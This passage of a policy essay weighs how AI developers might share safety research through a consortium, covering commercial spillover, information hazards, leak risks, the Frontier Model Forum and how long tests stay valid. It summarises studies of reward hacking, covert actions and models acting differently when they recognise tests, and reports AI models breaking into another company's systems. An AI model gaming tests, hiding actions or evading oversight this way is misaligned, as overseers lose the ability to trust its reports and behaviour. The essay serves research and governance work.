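That second correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested, but fell to 0.16 once they had tested twenty. Three developers would seldom have twenty comparable models of their own, so a consortium should also run its tests on many outside models before deciding that any of them is independent of capability.

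Some faults seem to get worse as models improve. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and notes early evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack, or that they misbehave more on their own. Such faults are good subjects for joint work because developers can't expect them to disappear in larger models.

### Newer evidence

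Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also produce training methods, so sharing it may help a rival improve its product. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect when Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 was making up a claim. They then used other probes to reward the model during training for withdrawing or correcting such claims.

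The trained model was 58 percent less likely to make things up when run with the probes, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Customers would pay for that improvement even without higher benchmark scores. Grading a correction with the probes cost about one-ninetieth as much as grading it with the larger model that had supplied the original labels. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate, so a rival would need both the probes and the training method to get the full benefit.

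Work on reward hacking also has commercial uses. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models stopped improving at the real task around the time they began to cheat, and others got worse. The timing doesn't prove that cheating was the cause, but a developer that could prevent it might well get a better coding model.

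A technique can help the product more clearly than it helps safety. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes two models trained in a setting that rewarded cheating, with some training on written principles mixed in. On ordinary coding problems, one model's score rose from 66 to 82 percent on one benchmark, and the other's rose from 49 to 57 percent on another. But on the main test of cheating, both cheated at least as much as models given ordinary chat training instead of the principles. They cheated less on a different test, at 26 and 24 percent compared with 37 percent.

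Other safety fixes have little visible effect on capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to fix ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour and saw the scores. The system rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in academic knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

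The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so a rival could probably use them too. In an early trial on a more advanced model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on them, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit that covered only the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

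The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human experts $150 an hour. If rivals can rediscover a repair this cheaply, its owner loses less by sharing it. The search system is more commercially sensitive than the repairs it finds, because a developer could probably also use it to improve coding or sales.

### Sorting techniques before sharing them

A consortium can sort a proposed technique by asking two questions.

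1. Does it measure a model, repair a particular fault, or train the model more generally?
2. Does using it raise scores on ordinary tasks, or make customers prefer the model?

The neutral convener can answer the second question without using any member's product, by testing several open-weight models before and after applying the technique. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the modified model's likely score range on any capability test lay entirely below the original model's. The convener would instead flag a technique if the modified model's range lay entirely above the original's. The members should agree on the tests in advance and include coding and long tasks for agents, which Chen and colleagues didn't use to check for lost capability.

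The convener should also ask people to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. RLHF lowered some benchmark scores while making GPT-3 much more attractive to users, so sorting techniques by benchmarks alone could have missed RLHF's commercial value.

The table applies the procedure to six techniques as if each were new. One of them, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), is steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction to try to reduce cheating.

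| Technique | Type | Effect on ordinary tasks or customers | What a consortium should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks | Measures | None from running the test | Share |
| Verifiable audits, which let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate | Measures | Probably none | Share |
| Automated researchers' methods for reducing deception | Repairs | Little change in three areas; coding unknown | Share if coding scores don't rise |
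| Steering against reward hacking | Repairs | May improve coding | Fund outsiders to develop it |
| Goodfire's probes used as rewards | Repairs | Standard scores steady, but fewer invented claims | License or delay |
| RLHF | Trains | People strongly prefer the result | Leave to each developer |

A technique's type can change over time, as it did when Goodfire turned its probes into rewards. Even an ordinary benchmark can become a training target. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that people who build safety benchmarks named "hill-climbing", which means changing a model repeatedly to raise its score, as one intended use. This is welcome if the benchmark measures safety well, but if it mostly tracks capability, the consortium has given its members a shared target for product development. The convener should therefore classify a technique again whenever someone finds a new use for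 it.

### Why developers publish anyway

Developers already publish many techniques that help their rivals. OpenAI explained RLHF in detail, and Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, released their code. A developer may gain more from wide adoption of its safety technique than it loses in sales, because a disaster at one company would hurt the others. If such a disaster would cost a developer $10 billion, giving up $20 million of profit is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. But nobody can measure a change that small, so executives would have to rely on judgement.

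Sharing also gives others a chance to find mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A rival that tries the method on a different model might catch some of them. There is also a little evidence that pooling findings speeds up the work. When Chen and colleagues stopped their five agents from reading one another's findings, the agents achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23.3 percent, though the researchers ran each version only once.

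However, a developer that publishes can choose what to release and when, often after it has already benefited from the work. A consortium asks it to commit to sharing before anyone knows what the research will find. Publication also leaves out much of what a rival needs. A company that read about RLHF in 2022 still had to hire contractors and collect its own rankings of model outputs, as OpenAI had done for 33,000 prompts.

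Experts who have looked for common ground between competitors have mostly found it outside training methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on a conference whose participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all speaking for themselves rather than their employers. It lists some ways of verifying claims about AI, standards for managing risk, and risk evaluations as work that competitors might want to share. It compares these with the safety information and standards that Boeing and Airbus share while competing to sell aircraft.

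### Ways to limit the advantage to rivals

The easiest precaution is to restrict the consortium to measurement, so that members build tests together but repair their own models in private. Good tests are especially useful when research is automated, because they give each developer's agents a target. Chen and colleagues needed three to five benchmarks for each fault, and found that optimising for only one didn't produce a repair that generalised. A consortium could supply that many, and its convener could keep one more test hidden to check the results. However, every developer would have to repeat the repair work, and some would do it badly.

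Delaying the sharing of a safety technique saves its owner money but can reduce the safety benefit by the same proportion. Suppose a technique earns its owner $4 million a month until rivals discover it for themselves after nine months. Sharing it immediately costs the owner $36 million. Waiting six months reduces the cost to $12 million, but rivals then get the technique three months early instead of nine, so both the cost and the benefit to their users' safety fall by two-thirds. A delay makes sense only when the commercial advantage fades faster than the safety benefit, such as when a repair attracts customers mainly around a product launch but protects people for as long as they use the model. Developers shouldn't delay sharing a repair for a fault that could kill people.

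Licensing lets a developer charge rivals for a safety technique it shares. This can work if the technique brings in new customers, such as hospitals that would otherwise have avoided AI. But if it only moves customers between developers, a rival gains no more than the owner loses, and no fee can leave both better off. The owner would also struggle to check whether a rival had kept to the terms of the licence. The drug consortium's patent rule suits shared evaluations better than it suits these techniques, because members use evaluations openly to produce results for others.

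Researchers outside the companies, who have no sales to protect, can do the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the steering study through its Alignment Project. Limited computing power restricted the researchers to one model and one main set of coding tasks. A consortium could give such teams computing power and access to retired models, and a government could pay their salaries.

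Outsiders' results help the companies that are behind more than the leader, but the leader doesn't have to share anything of its own. It might already know the answer and keep it secret while public money pays outsiders to find it. The outsiders' methods may also fail on the newest models. Chen and colleagues found that their repairs worked on somewhat larger models, but they didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long training on other tasks that frontier models usually receive.

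These precautions let developers work around this difference for most repairs. Joint safeguards need a similar check, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones also makes a product more pleasant to use. A member could share examples of attacks that its filter missed and keep the filter private. Evaluations need little such protection, as long as members can keep the improvements they make with them.

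Because a safety technique can also improve a rival's product, the drug consortium model doesn't work for jointly developing general training methods for the newest models. These methods are a large part of what frontier developers sell, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) says that some can also help people misuse a model. A leading developer would have to give up its advantage before knowing what it would get in return, and any fee high enough or delay long enough to satisfy it would remove most of the reason to share. The drug firms never attempted anything similar.

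## Findings that are dangerous to share

Some safety findings would give rivals no commercial advantage but are still risky to share, because they could help someone who wants to cause harm. The kidney project produced almost nothing of this kind, since knowing which protein shows up in an injured rat's urine doesn't help anyone poison people. But when AI developers test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the results may include a working attack.

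*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the types it lists apply most directly to AI safety research. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard because a well-prepared person may be able to work out the details, sometimes just from learning that something is possible. Pointing out an especially potent way of doing harm creates an attention hazard, even if the method is already public, because it saves an attacker from having to search through many others.

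Attention hazards pose a problem for a consortium. Bostrom observes that the more effectively defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A joint study that ranked the weaknesses of all the leading models would help developers decide what to fix first, but it would also show an attacker who obtained it where to start.

### Which AI results carry a hazard

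An attacker learns very little from a test of whether a model flatters its users or misleads its supervisors. The serious hazards come mostly from tests of biological and cyber capability, unpatched weaknesses, and details of failed safeguards.

Testers need correct answers to mark a model's responses about dangerous biology, so the marking guide can be a data hazard even if every model fails the test. Records of a model's successful attempts are dangerous for the same reason. A score alone reveals much less, although attackers could use a high one to choose which model to steal or misuse.

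Weaknesses such as flaws that AI finds in ordinary software and jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, are most dangerous before they are fixed. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can fix it for everyone at once. But users of ordinary software may take months to install a patch, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

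An explanation of why a safeguard failed can stay dangerous after the safeguard is fixed, because it may suggest another way around it. It is also the information rival developers most need, because they can use it to check their own safeguards for the same fault. A developer that removes every risky detail before sharing the explanation may leave rivals with nothing they can use.

### Are drug data harmless?

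Drug firms also hold knowledge that could help a poisoner. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a model that a small American company used to design drugs. The model normally steered away from toxic molecules, but the researchers directed it towards them for a Swiss conference on the security risks of new technology. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

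The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. Some of the predictions may be wrong, and producing a chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and skill that software doesn't supply. The experiment shows that knowledge gathered to make drugs safer can help with an early step towards a weapon, but not how much closer that step brings anyone to producing one.

Urbina and colleagues recommended that scientists discuss misuse at conferences and that universities teach students about it. They also wanted companies to adopt a code of conduct and have a hotline for reporting concerns to the authorities. They suggested offering access to models through an interface that lets the provider see and limit what people do. AI developers already offer many of their models this way.

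The two industries therefore differ in degree. A larger share of AI safety findings is dangerous, and those findings are easier to use for harm. Someone with a working jailbreak can use it immediately, whereas someone with the design of a toxic molecule still has to make it. One difference favors AI, since a developer can repair a model but a toxic molecule stays toxic. The gap between AI safety and drug safety is wide for the kidney markers but much narrower for eTOX, whose members pooled toxicity reports to train prediction software.

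### The chance of a leak

Suppose each member that holds a finding has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n such members is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, an invented figure, that chance is 14 percent with three members and 56 percent with sixteen. Each of the sixteen would have to cut its chance of leaking to just under 1 percent to match the smaller group's total risk. A dangerous finding is therefore easier to keep secret in a small consortium, where developers also find it harder to hide their results from each other.

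The risk also depends on how long the finding has to stay secret. The table keeps p at 5 percent a year.

| Time the finding must stay secret | Three members | Sixteen members |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| One year | 14% | 56% |
| Ten years | 79% | Over 99.9% |

A weakness that everyone can repair within a week is fairly safe to share, even among sixteen members. Keeping quiet is also risky, because attackers may find the weakness themselves. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of finding it in a rival's model within four weeks, at a steady rate. If a warning lets the rival repair the model in one week, that chance falls to about 9 percent, a reduction far larger than the risk added by a possible leak.

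The ten-year row applies to material such as the marking guide for a biology test, which no repair will make harmless. At this rate, even a consortium of three members would probably leak it eventually. A consortium should therefore not circulate such material. A convener that holds a copy counts as another member in the formula.

Leaks are unlikely to be independent, though. Members may use the same cloud provider or hire the same contractors, and a thief who breaks into the convener's systems could take everyone's findings at once. If leaks tend to happen together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one for a given p. If members always leaked together, that chance would stay at p however many members there were. But a larger group can also raise p. Its pooled findings attract more thieves, and an employee who shares access with thousands of others may not expect anyone to trace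 a leak.

Members also differ in how careful they are. If two members each have a 1 percent chance of leaking and a third has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 percent, and almost all of it comes from the third member. The number of people with access may well matter more than the number of companies, so three developers that each give access to 200 engineers could be less safe than sixteen that each give it to two.

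In the participation test, H covers only the harm a leak would do to the firm. A developer might therefore accept a risk of a leak that the public wouldn't, which is a good reason not to let the members set the security rules alone.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Some developers already exchange dangerous findings. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", which include help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and models acting on their own. The Forum therefore began with some of its members' most sensitive material, unlike the drug firms, which began with well-known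 poisons that nobody minded discussing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta takes part in this exchange even though Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The agreement lets recipients use the information only for certain purposes, such as improving evaluations, safeguards and incident response plans, or creating training data that closes a known safety gap. This last use would be hard to police because training that makes a model safer can also make it a better product.

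The Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but outsiders can't judge how well it works. The Forum hasn't released the full agreement, and its public accounts don't include the number of items shared, an example of a specific repair or any penalty for a leak.

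The Forum also announced in February that it would try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It planned to distribute some tools privately because their information hazards made them too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working to bring in other developers and exploring exchanges with governments. In June its executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to make public what a company had given it voluntarily (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A developer that fears a public records request will probably leave out the details that make its warning useful.

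In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Each company has a private reason to take part, because it loses customers to copied models. Its willingness to report copying is weak evidence that it would be as open about a failure that mainly endangers other people.

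### Government clearinghouses

A clearinghouse collects reports, checks them and passes them to whoever can act on them. Executive Order 14409 called for one to handle software vulnerabilities, and the White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

AI makes it possible to find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Gold Eagle's staff therefore remove duplicate reports, confirm that each flaw is real and decide which need attention first. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that they then disclose flaws through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. A company under attack still has to report the incident elsewhere. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that officials declined to name the participating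 companies, but Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that these companies include developers of open-source AI models.

A clearinghouse suits software flaws because someone can usually repair them, so most details need to stay secret only briefly. It can also give the details first to the company that will write the patch, and give everyone else the patch. This protects other users while limiting how many people know the details.

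Gold Eagle's legal basis is less secure. Companies that share cyber threat information rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement. The Act lapsed during a government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Trade groups warned in July that another lapse would put Gold Eagle at risk, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended the Act only until December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

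Even if the Act were permanent, it would probably not cover a warning that a model's filter lets through dangerous biology questions, because it covers signs of cyber threats and defences against them. A federal task force discussed reporting standards for AI developers on November 12 but adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Congress will have to write similar protections for biological findings if it wants developers to share them as readily as software flaws.

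### Training a model without exchanging data

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug firms, including Novartis, AstraZeneca and Bayer, trained shared prediction models on each other's data without seeing it. Their European project, MELLODDY, used federated learning, in which each firm keeps its data on its own computers and shares only the model.

Each firm receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own records and sends back the changes to the model's internal numbers. A coordinating system combines the changes, using encryption so that it can read only their total. It then sends the firms the improved model for another round. The MELLODDY firms also kept the last part of the model private, so rivals couldn't see which properties each firm was predicting. The firms reported modest gains in accuracy. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug firms have since used federated learning to improve OpenFold3,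 an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them.

AI developers could train a shared filter for dangerous requests in the same way. Each developer has records of customers trying to misuse its models, but it couldn't give those records to a rival because the customers' data is private and the requests are dangerous. Federated learning would let the filter learn from every developer's records.

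However, this method protects the records but does not limit what people can do with the finished model. If drug firms trained a model on pooled toxicity data, someone could direct it towards toxic molecules, as Urbina and colleagues did. Similarly, anyone who obtained the developers' shared filter could test requests against it in private until a dangerous one got through.

The records aren't fully protected either. Researchers have sometimes reconstructed training examples from the changes a participant sends back, and a finished model can memorise unusual examples. Encrypting the changes helps less in a small group, where members can learn a lot by subtracting their own contributions from the total. Nobody can inspect the pooled records for mistakes, so a member that labels harmless requests as dangerous will make the filter worse for everyone, and the others may struggle to find out why.

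### Who should see the details

Findings differ in how dangerous they are and for how long, so a consortium shouldn't apply one rule to all of them. Under tiered access, people who need a detail to do their work can see it, and others get a less dangerous version of the finding.

| Material | Who sees the details | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| Test for flattery or deception | Anyone | The same details |
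| Unrepaired flaw in a model | Named security staff at the affected developers | A description after the repair |
| Explanation of a failed safeguard | Members' safety staff and approved outside researchers | The type of failure and whether the repair worked |
| Marking guide for a biology test | A government holder and a few testers | A verdict on the model |

Developers already use tiered access for powerful models. In his testimony, Meserole cites programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give approved defenders early access to advanced cyber tools. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) also provides for developers and the government to choose "trusted partners" together. The weakness of such programmes is that someone has to decide whom to trust. A large bank will probably get access before a rural hospital, which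 may have weaker defences and need the help more. A consortium should publish its criteria for access and let applicants appeal, or its security rules may exclude smaller competitors.

Government custody makes most sense for material that will stay dangerous for years. Governments have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and criminal penalties for leaks. A government laboratory can also run a biology test on each developer's model without giving any developer the marking guide. This reduces the number of organizations holding dangerous material only if developers don't write equally dangerous guides of their own. Some will want to, because they need to test their models many times during training and can't wait for a government laboratory each time.

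The government may also have other uses for what it learns. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to be covered. The agency also spies on foreign computer networks, so it can have a reason to leave a software flaw unrepaired. A civilian institute would have less of a conflict of interest, so it would be a better holder for most findings. Foreign developers are unlikely to report weaknesses in their models to any American agency, so an international consortium would need a holder in more than one country.

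Releasing a verdict without details lets customers and regulators use a result they can't safely see in full. For example, the government institute proposed earlier could qualify a secret biology test and announce only whether each model stayed below the danger threshold. But if the institute announces that a model failed, attackers learn which model to try. If it announces passes immediately and withholds failures until the developer has fixed the model, attackers can treat a delay as a sign of failure. The institute could avoid this by testing models before release and announcing all its verdicts on fixed dates. It should also limit how often a developer can submit a slightly altered model, because enough verdicts would let the developer work out what the test contains and train its model to pass.

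### What secrecy costs

Independent scientists can't check a secret AI test the way anyone could examine the published evidence for the kidney markers, including the FDA reviewers' doubts about it. If the marking guide contains a wrong answer, the few people who can see it may never notice, and a developer whose model passed has no reason to look for the error. A developer can also keep an embarrassing result secret by calling it too dangerous to publish.

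Some of this checking can happen in private. The consortium could give a few outside scientists full access to a test and let them publish their conclusions without the members' permission, subject only to a security review. Two teams could mark the same answers separately, and the convener could publish how often they disagreed. Every secret finding should have a review date, after which the convener publishes it unless someone explains in writing why it is still dangerous. The convener should report each year how many findings it holds, how many it has released and how many led to repairs. The Forum could publish these figures now without helping an attacker. These measures would make the results of a secret test more believable, but a few chosen reviewers will still miss errors that a whole field would catch.

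Confidential sharing must not become a way to avoid reporting serious incidents. The Forum argues in its brief that taking part in an exchange shouldn't trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then share less. This is sensible for near-misses and early warnings. But if a model has broken into another company's systems, the developer's duty to report should depend on what happened, whether or not it has told the other members. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, both companies gave public accounts of intrusions by AI. Outsiders would have had much less to compare if either had told only a private forum.

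The consortium should also be open about the kinds of information it withholds. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. If the members state in advance that they never publish marking guides for biology tests, an attacker learns nothing about a guide's contents from its absence. Quietly removing one guide after publishing most of them would show the attacker which one to look for.

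## Whether results stay valid long enough to be useful

A test has to keep working until somebody can use the results, whether a consortium publishes it or keeps it secret. The kidney markers easily meet this requirement because a damaged kidney leaks much the same proteins whichever drug damaged it, and rats bred today have the same kind of kidney as the rats that Merck and Novartis dosed before 2008. If a new type of drug caused damage that a marker missed, regulators could narrow the marker's context of use, and the earlier results would still be valid.

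AI developers keep replacing the models that evaluations measure. A new model may pass every item on a test, which then can't distinguish it from a much stronger model. Its training data may have included the answers. Unlike a kidney in a drug safety study, it may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The old results still apply to the old model, but few customers may be using it after a year.

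### The drug timetable and the AI calendar

Collins and colleagues found median times for the three steps before the final package is submitted in the FDA's biomarker programme, and these add up to about 52 months. The sum is rough because each median comes from a different set of projects (43, 16 and 13). The FDA's database doesn't show how long the final stage takes, but Yang and colleagues found that reviews of the final package took 12.5 months on average in the related programme for questionnaires. A similar review time would bring the total to more than five years.

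Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn held the top position on this index, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that pace, the lead would change about 32 times in 52 months. A consortium that proposed a test in its letter of August 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, would submit its final package in December 2026.

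This comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and a slightly better model doesn't make a test useless. Drug firms also produce new molecules constantly, and the kidney markers stay valid. How long AI tests have stayed useful is better evidence.

### How long AI tests have lasted

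Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. It reports a record of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98 percent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected 12 of the problems in June and removed seven, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been due to faults in the test.

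ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company had tripled an older model's score in July by turning on the same two features. The context of use for an AI test therefore has to specify the harness, or two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

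SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, lost its usefulness in a different way. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after three engineers had checked each problem. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed. It found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

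OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On May 8, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

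| Test | Introduced | What happened | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Its publisher abandoned it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | A model scored 98% in September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | A model scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness | 6 months |
| METR's enlarged suite | January 2026 | Long measurements became unreliable in May 2026 | 3 months |

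All four tests measure general ability, but models can reach the top score on tests of dangerous abilities just as fast. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a security test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 percent. That score is still a useful warning about Astra, but the test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous.

### When a model recognises the test

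Models can often tell when they are being tested, which is an additional problem for tests of deception and other bad behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model which kind each record was, using up to five questions chosen to bring out that model's best performance. They scored the answers with the same measure the FDA's reviewers used for kidney markers, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

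The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' product lines, the newest model scored highest. The study measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model might never consider on its own that it is being tested, or might consider it and behave the same way. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The researchers added statements about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the model took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from the people it was working for. So the model's behaviour in those tests depended at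 least partly on whether it believed it was being tested.

Later results are less clear. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models in 2026 and found at most small effects on their answers. It also cites researchers who adjusted models' awareness of tests and found effects whose size and even direction varied between models. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation is real.

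Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it suspects it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but says it is likely that models are sometimes aware without writing it down. Such remarks are common in other settings. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that their rate rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

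*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document from the same year in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The kidney project did not have to consider whether its rats recognised that they were being tested.

A consortium may be better placed than outsiders to work on this. The same paper describes researchers who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Every developer has the access to do that with its own frontier model, but outside testers seldom do. Developers also hold many real conversations. Li and colleagues had to collect conversations from public sources, and found that scores depended noticeably on which company's model had produced them.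 They recommend comparing a model's tests with real use of models from the same family. Each member could run that comparison on its own computers and send the convener only the score, so no customer's conversation would leave the company.

### Fast experiments and slow agreement

However, AI research is much faster than drug research. An animal study can take months, while many AI experiments take hours or days. METR's evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day but in practice takes at least one or two weeks. Software breaks, and people have to check whether the model cheated. That is still fast enough to test every important release.

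The drug programme was slow because of planning and reviews, not the rat experiments. In most of the kidney studies, staff dosed the rats for only one to three weeks. Of the 52 months, applicants spent 32 getting from an accepted letter to a finished plan, and the FDA spent 20 on reviews. An AI consortium that could run a test in a week but took a year to agree on it would lose most of the advantage of faster testing.

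Writing a good test is also slow. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks to find out how long they take. For SWE-bench Verified, experts reviewed 1,699 problems to select 500, many of which still turned out to be faulty. AI agents can speed up the checking. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a review that relied heavily on agents found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. Agents are useful for a first pass, but a consortium would still need engineers.

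Tests take longer as models improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models work on their own for weeks to rebuild existing programs. Tests like that are no faster than a short rat study.

Suppose a consortium takes four months to get from a proposal to an approved test, which would be remarkably quick by the FDA's standards. If the test stays useful for 14 months from the proposal, 71 percent of its useful life is left at approval. If it stays useful for only six months, a third is left. The hypothetical drug firm in the participation test needed about 28 percent to make joining worthwhile, so a six-month test would barely be worth joining for. Members would do better to put most of their joint effort into things they can reuse.

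### What outlasts a test

The procedure for validating a test is the result most likely to stay valid long enough to be useful. The measure that the FDA's reviewers applied to rat urine in 2008 worked just as well for Li and colleagues' AI models in 2026, although the two projects were otherwise very different. A procedure for deception tests could require the convener to plant known faults in several models, have two teams look for them without knowing which models are faulty, and report both the faults the teams found and their false alarms. This procedure would not depend on which model is currently the best.

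In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used a procedure of this kind to replace problems that had become too easy. They chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, gave every model a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs that a computer program could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent. No answer key could leak, because nobody knew the answers. Once models solve these problems, the organisers can pick others and keep the same rules. Few safety tests have an automatic checker this reliable, so their procedures will need more human judgement.

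Epoch AI's capability index is another method that stays useful when its contents change. Epoch recalculates all the scores together when it adds models or benchmark results. Old scores may shift slightly, but people can still compare models from different years after individual benchmarks have become useless.

Incident categories can last if they describe what happened rather than the technology involved. "The model used a system without permission" would cover a chatbot with a web browser as well as hundreds of agents working together. A category such as "harmful chatbot reply" would be out of date much sooner. Some incidents won't fit any category, so the consortium should collect them under a general heading and review them yearly for new patterns.

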